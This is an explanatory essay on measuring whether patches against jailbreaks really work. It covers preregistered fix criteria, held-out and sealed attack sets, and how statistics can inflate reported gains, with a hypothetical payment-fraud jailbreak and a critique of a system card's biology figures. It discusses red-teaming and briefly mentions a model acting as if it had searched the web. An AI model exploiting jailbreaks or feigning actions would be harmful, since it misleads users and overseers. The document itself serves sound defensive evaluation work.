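When a round finds few weaknesses, new attackers can help show whether the model or the red team explains the result. If two teams attack the same version independently, the overlap in their findings gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both missed. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. If one team finds 20 weaknesses, the other finds 15, and 5 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 5 = 60. The teams have found 30 between them, so about 30 remain. The true number is probably higher, because weaknesses that are easy for everyone to find inflate the overlap. The teams also need a common rule for deciding when two attacks exploit the same weakness.

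The same attackers should also work on the old version, which serves as the positive control described earlier. But what they learn from attacking one version may give them a head start on the other. The team can have half the attackers start with the old version and half with the patched one, or give each attacker only one version, chosen at random.

An automated attacker can start from scratch on each version of the model, so what it learned from earlier versions need not affect the results. If the developers have upgraded the attacker since the previous round, they should run the upgraded attacker on the old model too. Davies expects attacks to grow more sophisticated as defences improve, so a patched model may be much harder to break than its predecessor even if its attack success rate is the same as the predecessor's a round earlier.

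## Writing down the fix criterion before testing

For every test described so far, the team must choose which attacks to run, how many attempts each one gets, who judges the answers, and how low the attack success rate must fall before the weakness counts as fixed. A fix criterion is a written statement of that condition. A team that makes these choices after seeing the results can pass a patch that would have failed under equally reasonable choices.

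Preregistration means recording the choices, with a time stamp, before collecting the data. Medicine adopted it before psychology did. Drug regulators once treated the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety, and Kaur traces the modern demand for large, preregistered trials to the failures that followed, including thalidomide. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) describes a 2015 project that repeated published psychology studies. Statistically significant results were reported in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the repeats, and the effects in the repeats were about half as large. Preregistered studies since then have tended to report smaller effects and more null results. This is consistent with preregistration removing false positives, though researchers who preregister may also be more careful in other ways.

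### What registration prevents

Suppose a patched model has a true attack success rate of 8%, and the team has informally agreed to accept five or fewer successes in 100 attacks. The model has an 18% chance of passing. In the test, seven attacks succeed, and someone points out that two were unrealistic. If the team would always drop up to two successful attacks, the chance of passing rises to 45%.

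This can happen without dishonesty. The two attacks may be unrealistic, but the team looked for flaws only in the attacks that worked. The team could also raise the threshold to 8%, switch to a more lenient judge, or run another round and hope for a better number. Each change might be defensible if the team had made it before seeing the results.

The choice of judge can change a study's findings. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside scaffolds, programs that run a model in several steps or split a task among several calls. Replacing the language-model judge with a simple rule for spotting refusals would have changed four of five exploratory findings and reversed some of them. In the main analysis, a scaffold with a second agent as critic lowered measured safety by 0.8 points, but 74% of 384 alternative analyses,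 run on five of the models, found a significant improvement.

Vaccaro got a similar spread from a simulation of anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings, the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher who reported only one combination could have supported almost any conclusion.

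### A vague criterion and a complete one

Suppose a red team finds a jailbreak that gets a model to help with payment fraud, and names it Lantern. A vague fix criterion would be that the patch "substantially reduces Lantern's success rate without harming ordinary use." A fall from 60% to 40% might satisfy this criterion, and so might a fall caused entirely by regression to the mean.

A complete criterion could look like this:

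| Item | What the team commits to |
|---|---|
| Target | Fewer than 5% of new Lantern attacks work at least once in ten attempts |
| Pass mark | At most 3 successful attacks out of 184 |
| Maximum rounds | Three release tests |
| Error budget | At most a 5% chance of ever passing a version that misses the target, divided equally among the three tests |
| Attack source | An outside red team that knows the weakness but not the patch, with one attack per template |
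| Judge | A named model version with a fixed grading prompt at temperature zero; people who don't know which version answered check every flagged answer |
| Baseline | The unpatched model faces the same attacks, and the test counts only if at least 55 of them work |
| Over-refusal | On 800 harmless prompts that resemble Lantern, the whole 95% interval for the rise in refusals lies below 2 points |
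| Sealed set | 200 more attacks from the same red team, which an outside evaluator holds and uses once, after the release decision |
| After a failed test | Developers learn only that the version failed, and build the next patch from development attacks |
| After the third failure | The payment features stay off, and any later claim of a fix must report all three failures |

The same 184 attacks can be used in all three release tests because the developers learn only whether a version passed. The baseline row checks that the attacks are strong enough to show anything.

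This criterion covers only attacks written without access to the patched model. To claim that the patch also resists adaptive attackers, the team would have to register a second test with a fixed attacker budget.

Vaccaro's template for registering experiments adds fields for details that are easy to forget, such as the exact model version, the full text of every prompt and the treatment of blank or unreadable answers. It also has a field for the pilot history, meaning how many versions of the test the researchers tried before choosing this one. A team that tried fifteen grading prompts and registered the one that flagged the fewest answers should have to disclose the other fourteen.

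### Choosing the sample size

The pass mark of 3 out of 184 comes from two requirements. A version at exactly 5% should pass a single test at most 1.67% of the time, which is a third of the error budget. A good version should usually pass. For each number of successes the team might allow, it can use the binomial distribution to find the smallest test that meets the first requirement, then check the second:

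| Successes allowed | Attacks needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | If it is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 45% | 20% |
| 1 | 119 | 67% | 31% |
| 3 | 184 | 89% | 50% |
| 5 | 243 | 96% | 64% |

Demanding a perfect result needs the fewest attacks, but it would reject more than half of the versions with a true rate of 1%. It also overstates how strongly a single success counts against the fix. A model with a 1% rate would be expected to fail about five times in 520 prompts, so in Kaur's comparison of a 1% rate with a 0.5% rate, a run of that length with one success still cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of almost 7. A clean run cuts them by a factor of almost 14.

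These numbers assume independent attacks. With ten related variants per template, as in the earlier example, the team would need roughly 1,010 attacks (from 101 templates) instead of 184.

A team that can't do this should weaken its claim before testing. With 60 independent attacks and the same error allowance, the team can conclude only that the rate is below 6.6%, even if no attack succeeds. Registering a target of 7% is better than registering 5% and arguing about the result afterwards.

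The over-refusal test needs its own sample-size calculation. Suppose the old model refuses 5% of the harmless prompts and the patch changes nothing. If each version gets different prompts, the team needs about 1,860 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of showing that the refusal rate rose by less than 2 percentage points. If both versions get the same prompts and the verdicts differ on 4% of them, about 790 prompts are enough.

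### Recording deviations

Almost no plan is carried out exactly as written, so a registration needs a log of changes. For each change, the team should record the date, the original plan, what it did instead, the reason, and whether anyone had already seen results. Where possible, it should also report what the result would have been under the original plan.

Gringras's study has a log of this kind with nine entries. They include a configuration error that limited answers in the scaffolded runs to half the registered length, a change of statistical model, and the addition of a sixth AI model. Gringras also found that the registered test items for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, did not measure sycophancy. Gringras kept them as a control and added new items through a dated addendum.

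The log lets a reader judge which changes matter. GPT-5.2 didn't allow the registered temperature setting, so Gringras repeated the main analysis without that model. The largest effect, a 7.3-point fall in measured safety under one scaffold, became 7.4 points. Two much smaller effects changed in statistical significance, so those results are less trustworthy.

### Registered studies so far

Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. The study includes no count to support this, and there are exceptions, but the claim is probably fair for published work.

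Before collecting data, Gringras calculated that 500 cases per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 5.8 points from a 90% safety rate. Gringras also registered a 2-point margin, within which any difference would count as practically equivalent. Two scaffolds each lowered measured safety by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant but within the margin. Without a margin fixed in advance, a researcher could have called the same result harmful or negligible to suit a preferred conclusion.

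OpenAI has registered forecasts of how often a model would misbehave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.4 Thinking write the next reply, and counted the bad replies in 20 categories. They registered their first forecasts on March 6, before the release. They then improved the method and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

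After seeing the outcomes, they found two errors. One had made a rival forecasting method look worse than it was. The other was a copying mistake, which gave the previous model's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Both errors favoured OpenAI's new method. The p-values for its two main comparisons changed at each stage:

| Version of the forecast | Better than assuming no change from the previous model | Better than a forecast from difficult test prompts |
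|---|---|---|
| March 6 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20 | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The first comparison never came close to significance. The last figure in the second column, 0.047, is below 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say it shouldn't count as confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Without the registration, a reader might have seen only that figure. The method also underestimated the rate of one behaviour, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

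These are rates in ordinary use, with no red team or patch involved, but the same procedure would work for a patch. A team could register the success rate it expects new attacks to have and later publish the forecast beside the result.

### Registering before the next model exists

Ordinary preregistration is weaker for language model experiments than for drug trials, where the data don't exist yet when the researchers register. Because a language model is always available, a researcher can run the whole experiment privately and register it afterwards. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering the analysis with a list of eligible model families, then running it on the first eligible model released after registration.

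Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In the first, models looked for AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, and in the second, they judged which of two days' food diaries had fewer calories. The researchers tried 11 prompts and settings on 20 models and noted which produced a false effect. About 74% of the false effects in the first task and 73% in the second disappeared on the next model. In their own registered run, six of seven disappeared. The median wait for a new model was 10.3 days.

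Much of this may be regression to the mean. In the diary task, a result counted as a false effect if the model chose the second day at least 53 times out of 100. If each result were an independent draw around 50%, it would reach 53 by chance 31% of the time, so 69% of the false effects would disappear on the next model. Thomas and colleagues observed close to that rate. The method still blocks false results, but new diaries might have blocked many of them without waiting for the next model.

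A patching team can easily use the same idea, because it writes the criterion before the next version of its model exists, so nobody can adjust the test to suit that version. The developers can still tailor the model to the test, so they must not see the attacks.

### General procedures for evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers state what their safeguards must achieve and against whom, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessment, and then decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. Stating the requirements first is a large part of preregistration. But because developers decide what is sufficient last, they could follow all five steps and still choose the pass mark after seeing the results.

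The institute's later paper, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, describes a hypothetical developer that measures how much effort it takes to evade its safeguards, puts the result into a model of real-world misuse, and compares the estimated risk with a level set in advance. During deployment, a bounty programme or continuous testing keeps the estimate current. Unlike the invented 5% target above, this method connects the pass mark to actual harm, but it depends on estimates of how many people would attempt misuse and how easily they would give up.

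*PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, describes a more general six-phase procedure, from setting goals to the final report. Evaluators register their plan at the end of the third phase, before they collect data, and explain every deviation from it in the sixth. One worked example is a red-team search for prompts that make GPT-3 state falsehoods. The phases cover a single evaluation, so a patching team would need to add a maximum number of rounds and an error budget.

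### What company frameworks fix in advance

The large AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe when they will release a model. The frameworks commit the companies to certain kinds of safeguards and review, but are much less specific about test results.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company won't deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". An internal advisory group makes recommendations and OpenAI's leadership decides, but the framework doesn't define what counts as sufficient. In May 2026, OpenAI still called this framework the foundation of its approach. By August it was preparing a new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September,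 OpenAI says structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and that it is still writing the framework for this.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, says the company can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold, and it asks developers for a "strong argument" that the risk is low. Earlier versions fixed more in advance, setting required safeguards for each capability level and committing Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

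In its current policy, Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which comes close to a fix criterion. Because the comparison is with a fixed original, it also guards against the bio-creep described earlier. To make the promise testable, Anthropic would still need to specify the attacks, the measure of robustness and the largest shortfall it would accept.

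Some independent checks are also weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. One framework scored 10% on the criterion that outsiders repeat its safeguard tests, because outside experts only supplemented the internal team and the company gave no details of the process.

Anthropic has a reasonable excuse for leaving a detailed test out of its policy, because the test could be obsolete within months. The policy could instead require the company to register a complete criterion shortly before each release test, and leave the details to whoever writes the criterion.

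### Urgent patches

Suppose Lantern becomes public on a Friday and the developers have a filter ready that evening. It would be unreasonable to leave the model exposed for weeks while a red team writes 384 attacks.

The team should ship the filter. It only needs to believe that the filter will probably help and is unlikely to do much damage, but it needs the registered test before it can say that the filter works. On Friday the company can announce that it has deployed a filter and not yet measured its effect. It should check over-refusal quickly, because any damage to ordinary users starts at once, and it should register a deadline for the full test so that the test isn't put off indefinitely.

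Registration need not take long. Most of the criterion for Lantern would suit any jailbreak, so a team can keep a template and fill in the name of the weakness, the attack source and the date.

Much red teaming needs no registration. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that people often use it only to show that some bad behaviour is possible, or to discover problems nobody had thought of. A team can explore freely as long as it doesn't present the exploration as a measurement.

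### Attacks that change faster than plans

A list of attacks registered in March may be out of date by May. To keep the attacks current, the team can instead register a rule for collecting them, such as "all working jailbreaks that the bounty programme receives in the two weeks after the patch is finished".

Vaccaro also allows staged plans, which specify in advance how early results will change later steps. For Lantern, the plan might require the red team to write a new set of attacks before anyone tests the patch if fewer than 55 work on the unpatched model.

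The team can file a dated amendment for changes that nobody foresaw, provided it hasn't seen the results. OpenAI's April 20 update was a legitimate amendment, but it changed one p-value from 0.13 to 0.006, so readers need the results for both versions of the plan. If a new kind of jailbreak appears halfway through a test, the team should finish the test it registered, report the new attack separately, and write a new criterion for it.

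### Criteria that people can game

Attackers can learn from a published criterion which harms the company is testing, and developers can learn exactly what to aim for. If the criterion covers only payment fraud, a developer under pressure may build a patch that blocks only payment fraud.

A sealed registration reduces this problem. The team deposits the full document with an outside party, or publishes only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. Changing one letter of the file would change the code, so once the team releases the document, anyone can confirm that it hasn't changed. Developers can know the target rate and the over-refusal limit without knowing the attacks.

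Sealing creates a loophole, because a team could deposit ten criteria and reveal only the one its patch happened to meet. The registry should therefore number each team's sealed plans and open all of them by a fixed date, including those for patches that failed.

A team could also run the test privately and register it only after the patch has passed. Vaccaro concedes that registration can't stop someone determined to cheat in behavioural experiments, where the researcher controls everything, and relies on disclosure of the pilot history to make cheating riskier. Patching teams can go further by having an outside evaluator hold the attacks and run the test, so that the developers can't run it privately first.

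## Splitting a reported improvement into its parts

A team that has a re-run baseline, held-out attacks and a sealed set can estimate how much each cause contributed to a measured fall in the attack success rate.

Suppose a red team has found 900 independent attacks that each worked once against the old model. Before anyone builds a patch, the team randomly divides them into three sets of 300. (If the attacks shared templates, it would divide whole templates.) The developers build the patch from one set, use another to choose among versions of it, and seal the last until they have chosen. The team then runs every attack once on the old model and once on the patched one:

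| Set of 300 attacks | When found | Old model, re-run | Patched model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% | 62% | 9% |
| Held-out, used to choose the version | 100% | 62% | 31% |
| Sealed | 100% | 62% | 36% |

A report that compared the 100%, which is true by construction, with the 9% would show a fall of 91 points. That fall splits as follows:

| Part | Subtraction | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Regression to the mean | 100 − 62 | 38 |
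| Fit to known attacks | (62 − 9) − (62 − 31) | 22 |
| Selection between versions | (62 − 31) − (62 − 36) | 5 |
| Gain on unseen attacks of the same kind | 62 − 36 | 26 |

The patch therefore stops 26 of every 62 attacks that would otherwise have worked, or 42%. That is a worthwhile reduction, but much smaller than the 91% in the report. Attackers who study the patched model may reduce it further.

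The split of the 27 points into 22 and 5 is partly a convention. Luck in choosing a version lowered the rate on the held-out set, but it lowered the rate on the known attacks only if the team also looked at that rate when choosing. If the team didn't, all 27 points come from fitting to known attacks. The 26-point gain is the same either way.

### How precise each part is

Because the team divided the attacks at random, it can estimate the selection part directly from the patched model's rates on two sets, 36% and 31%. The standard error is √(0.36 × 0.64 / 300 + 0.31 × 0.69 / 300) = 0.038, or 3.8 points. The same method gives the other rows:

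| Part | Points | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression to the mean | 38 | 2.8 | 32.5 to 43.5 |
| Fit to known attacks | 22 | 3.1 | 15.8 to 28.2 |
| Selection between versions | 5 | 3.8 | −2.5 to 12.5 |
| Gain on unseen attacks | 26 | 3.9 | 18.3 to 33.7 |

The team can be confident that three of the parts are real, but it can't distinguish the selection part from zero. It would need about 1,400 attacks in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point selection effect. Sets that large are rarely worth the work, since the sealed set already measures the gain without the selection effect.

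The errors in the parts are also linked. If the 31% is 3 points too low by chance, the estimate of the fit to known attacks will be 3 points too small and the estimate of the selection part 3 points too large.

Comparing the two models attack by attack gives a more precise estimate of the gain. If 30% of the sealed attacks work only on the old model and 4% work only on the patched one, the standard error of the gain drops to 3.0 points, and the interval narrows to 20.1–31.9 points. Outsiders rarely have results for each attack, but *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* provides a rule of thumb based on comparisons of many pairs of models. On most benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score, which would be 2.8 points here.

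Related attacks widen all the intervals. If each set of 300 attacks consisted of ten variants of each of 30 templates, and variants of the same template had the correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier, the set would provide about as much information as 55 independent attacks. The interval for the gain would then run from 8 to 44 points.

### When the sets are not comparable

The subtraction assumes that the three sets are equally strong against the old model. Suppose the red team writes the sealed attacks later, in a hurry, and only 50% of them work on the old model. If the patch stops the same share as before, 29% still work on the patched model. The fall on the sealed set is then 21 points instead of 26, and the apparent selection part doubles from 5 points to 10, although the patch is the same.

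Ratios would solve the problem here, because 29/50 and 36/62 are both 58%. But a patch may stop a larger share of weak attacks than of strong ones, and then ratios are misleading too.

A team might try to repair a weak set by picking new attacks whose measured success rates match those of the known ones. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) shows why this can fail. It re-examines the new ImageNet test set built by Recht and colleagues, who asked about ten people per picture whether they accepted its label, then matched new pictures to old ones by the share who did. The new pictures probably came from a pool with more poor candidates, so a high score was more likely to be luck for them than for the old ones.

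Engstrom and colleagues remeasured each picture with 40 people. The average acceptance rate was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas the original measurements had put the new pictures 2 points ahead. Correcting for this error left only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy unexplained.

Their simple model of the error also applies to attacks. Suppose the known attacks succeed 60% of the time on average and a pool of new attacks 50%, with success rates that follow Beta(3, 2) and Beta(2, 2) distributions. If the team tries each attack four times and picks new ones to match the known ones' scores, the chosen attacks' true success rate will average only 55%. With ten tries each, it will average 57%. The team can detect the remaining difference only by running the chosen attacks again, because it picked them to match the known attacks' original scores.

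The split also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models. With the earlier judge's 90% catch rate and 3% false-alarm rate, every difference between two rates shrinks to 87% of its true size, so the measured gain of 26 points would be a true gain of about 30. If the judge's error rates change with the patch, this simple correction doesn't work. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two kinds of judge often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

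### When only "before" and "after" are public

Outsiders usually have much less information. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by FAR.AI, argues that AI companies should report safety results from before and after their mitigations, and describes gaps in what leading companies publish. Even when both sets of results are public, they may support only a narrow claim.

Chouldechova and colleagues separate the description of a test from the conclusions people draw from it. "The rate fell from 100% to 9%" describes what happened in the test. "Attacks of this kind now succeed less often" is a claim about attacks outside the test. To say "the model is safer" is also to judge that these attacks are the ones that matter. The two rates alone support the description but not the other two claims.

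In the invented example, each further result lowers the largest gain a reader should believe in:

| Published results | Largest plausible gain on unseen attacks |
|---|---|
| 100% before and 9% after, on the known attacks | 91 points |
| The re-run baseline of 62% as well | 53 points |
| 62% and 31% on the held-out attacks as well | 31 points |
| 62% and 36% on the sealed set as well | 26 points, give or take 8 |

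The first three limits ignore sampling error and assume that the patch works no better on unseen attacks than on the attacks in the published test. A reader who has only the first two rows also can't rule out a gain of zero, because the patch might fit only the known attacks. A reader who has the held-out result and knows how many versions the team compared can estimate the selection effect. For 16 equally good versions and 300 attacks, the effect would be at most about 5 points on average.

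An outside reader could put these questions to the developers, starting with the ones that decide whether the two rates are comparable at all:

1. What counts as a success, and did both models face the same number of attempts?
2. Did the developers run the old model again for this comparison, with the same judge and settings?
3. Did anyone pick the attacks because they had worked on the old model? If so, does the "before" figure come from those first successes or from a later run?
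4. Did the developers use these attacks, or others from the same source, to build the patch?
5. How many versions did they score on these attacks before choosing one?
6. What was the success rate on attacks that nobody used until after that choice?
7. How many independent attacks were there, and does the error bar cover the choice of attacks as well as the variation between runs?
8. Did people check the judge's verdicts on both models?
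9. How did the refusal rate on harmless requests change?
10. How long did attackers work on the new model itself, and what did they find?

Developers can answer many of these questions only if they kept the result of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because the logged data from earlier work wasn't detailed enough to reanalyse.

### The biology figure for GPT-6 Astra

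OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a fall almost exactly as large as the one in the invented example. On a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about high-risk biology, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%, so the attack success rate fell 91.5 percentage points, from 94.2% to 2.7%. OpenAI tested the models without the classifiers and other safeguards it adds in production.

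| What a reader needs | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|
| Both models' rates on the same prompts | Yes, with 95% intervals |
| Number of prompts | Not given, but the intervals fit about 400 |
| How OpenAI selected the prompts | Automated attackers wrote them to jailbreak earlier GPT models; no details of any filtering |
| Attacks from a source kept out of training | Half the prompts, with no separate result |
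| Number of Astra versions scored on the set | Not given |
| A sealed set | None mentioned |
| The judge's error rate on each model | Not given |
| Refusals of harmless biology prompts | Up from 1.1% to 2.2% |

Regression to the mean probably explains little of this fall. If OpenAI had kept only prompts that worked on Sol and reported those first successes, Sol's refusal rate would be zero. Sol's rate is 5.8% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking's is 11.5%, so both figures probably come from fresh runs. They may not describe the models as first released, since OpenAI says its comparison values can come from later versions. Taking a "before" figure from an older document isn't safe either, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that policies, graders and datasets change, so scores from different cards are generally not comparable.

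The result for the held-out attacker is missing, but the overall rates are extreme enough to limit what it could be. Even if every successful attack on Astra came from the held-out attacker's half, the success rate on that half would be only 5.4%. Even if all of Sol's refusals fell in the same half, the success rate against Sol there would be 88.4%. The success rate on the held-out attacker's prompts therefore fell by at least 83 points, and a fit to the training attackers can explain at most 8.5 of the 91.5 points. OpenAI doesn't describe how much the two groups of attackers have in common, so this is evidence about only one unseen source.

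Selection can't explain much of the improvement either. If Astra's true rate were 4% and OpenAI had used these 400 prompts to pick the best of 100 equally good versions, luck would have lowered the measured rate by about 2.5 points. The judge would have to miss more than 85% of Astra's harmful answers to turn a true rate of 20% into a measured 2.7%. That seems unlikely, but nothing in the card rules it out.

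The real gain is therefore probably between 80 and 100 points for fixed prompts of this kind. The figure gives no useful lower limit on the gain against attackers who adapt their prompts to Astra, because the prompts tested were aimed at older models and couldn't change when Astra refused.

Other results in the card suggest that Astra is more robust in general, but by less than 91.5 points. OpenAI reports an improvement against attackers that adapted over several turns and differed from those used in training. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested both models with safeguards on. The share of requests that the models answered but should have refused fell from 33.8% to 17.1%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 4.7%. The requests were not necessarily jailbreaks, so these results can't be used to correct the biology figure.

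The security company Gray Swan tested prompt injection with 1,810 attacks from its competitions in early 2026, before OpenAI released either model. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell by 69%, from 27.0% to 8.5%. The reduction on the biology prompts was 97%, although the two tests cover different harms. OpenAI also re-ran old jailbreaks on Astra and found "no material regressions", but the card doesn't include their success rates.

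The bound from the two halves is much weaker for the cyber figure mentioned earlier, the fall from 41% to 8.5%, which comes from the same evaluation. OpenAI published that figure two days before the card, without an interval or an account of where the attacks came from. The card includes both, but the change on the held-out attacker's half could still be anything from a 17-point rise to an 82-point fall. A rise is improbable given the biology result. OpenAI could show the actual change by publishing the rates for each half.
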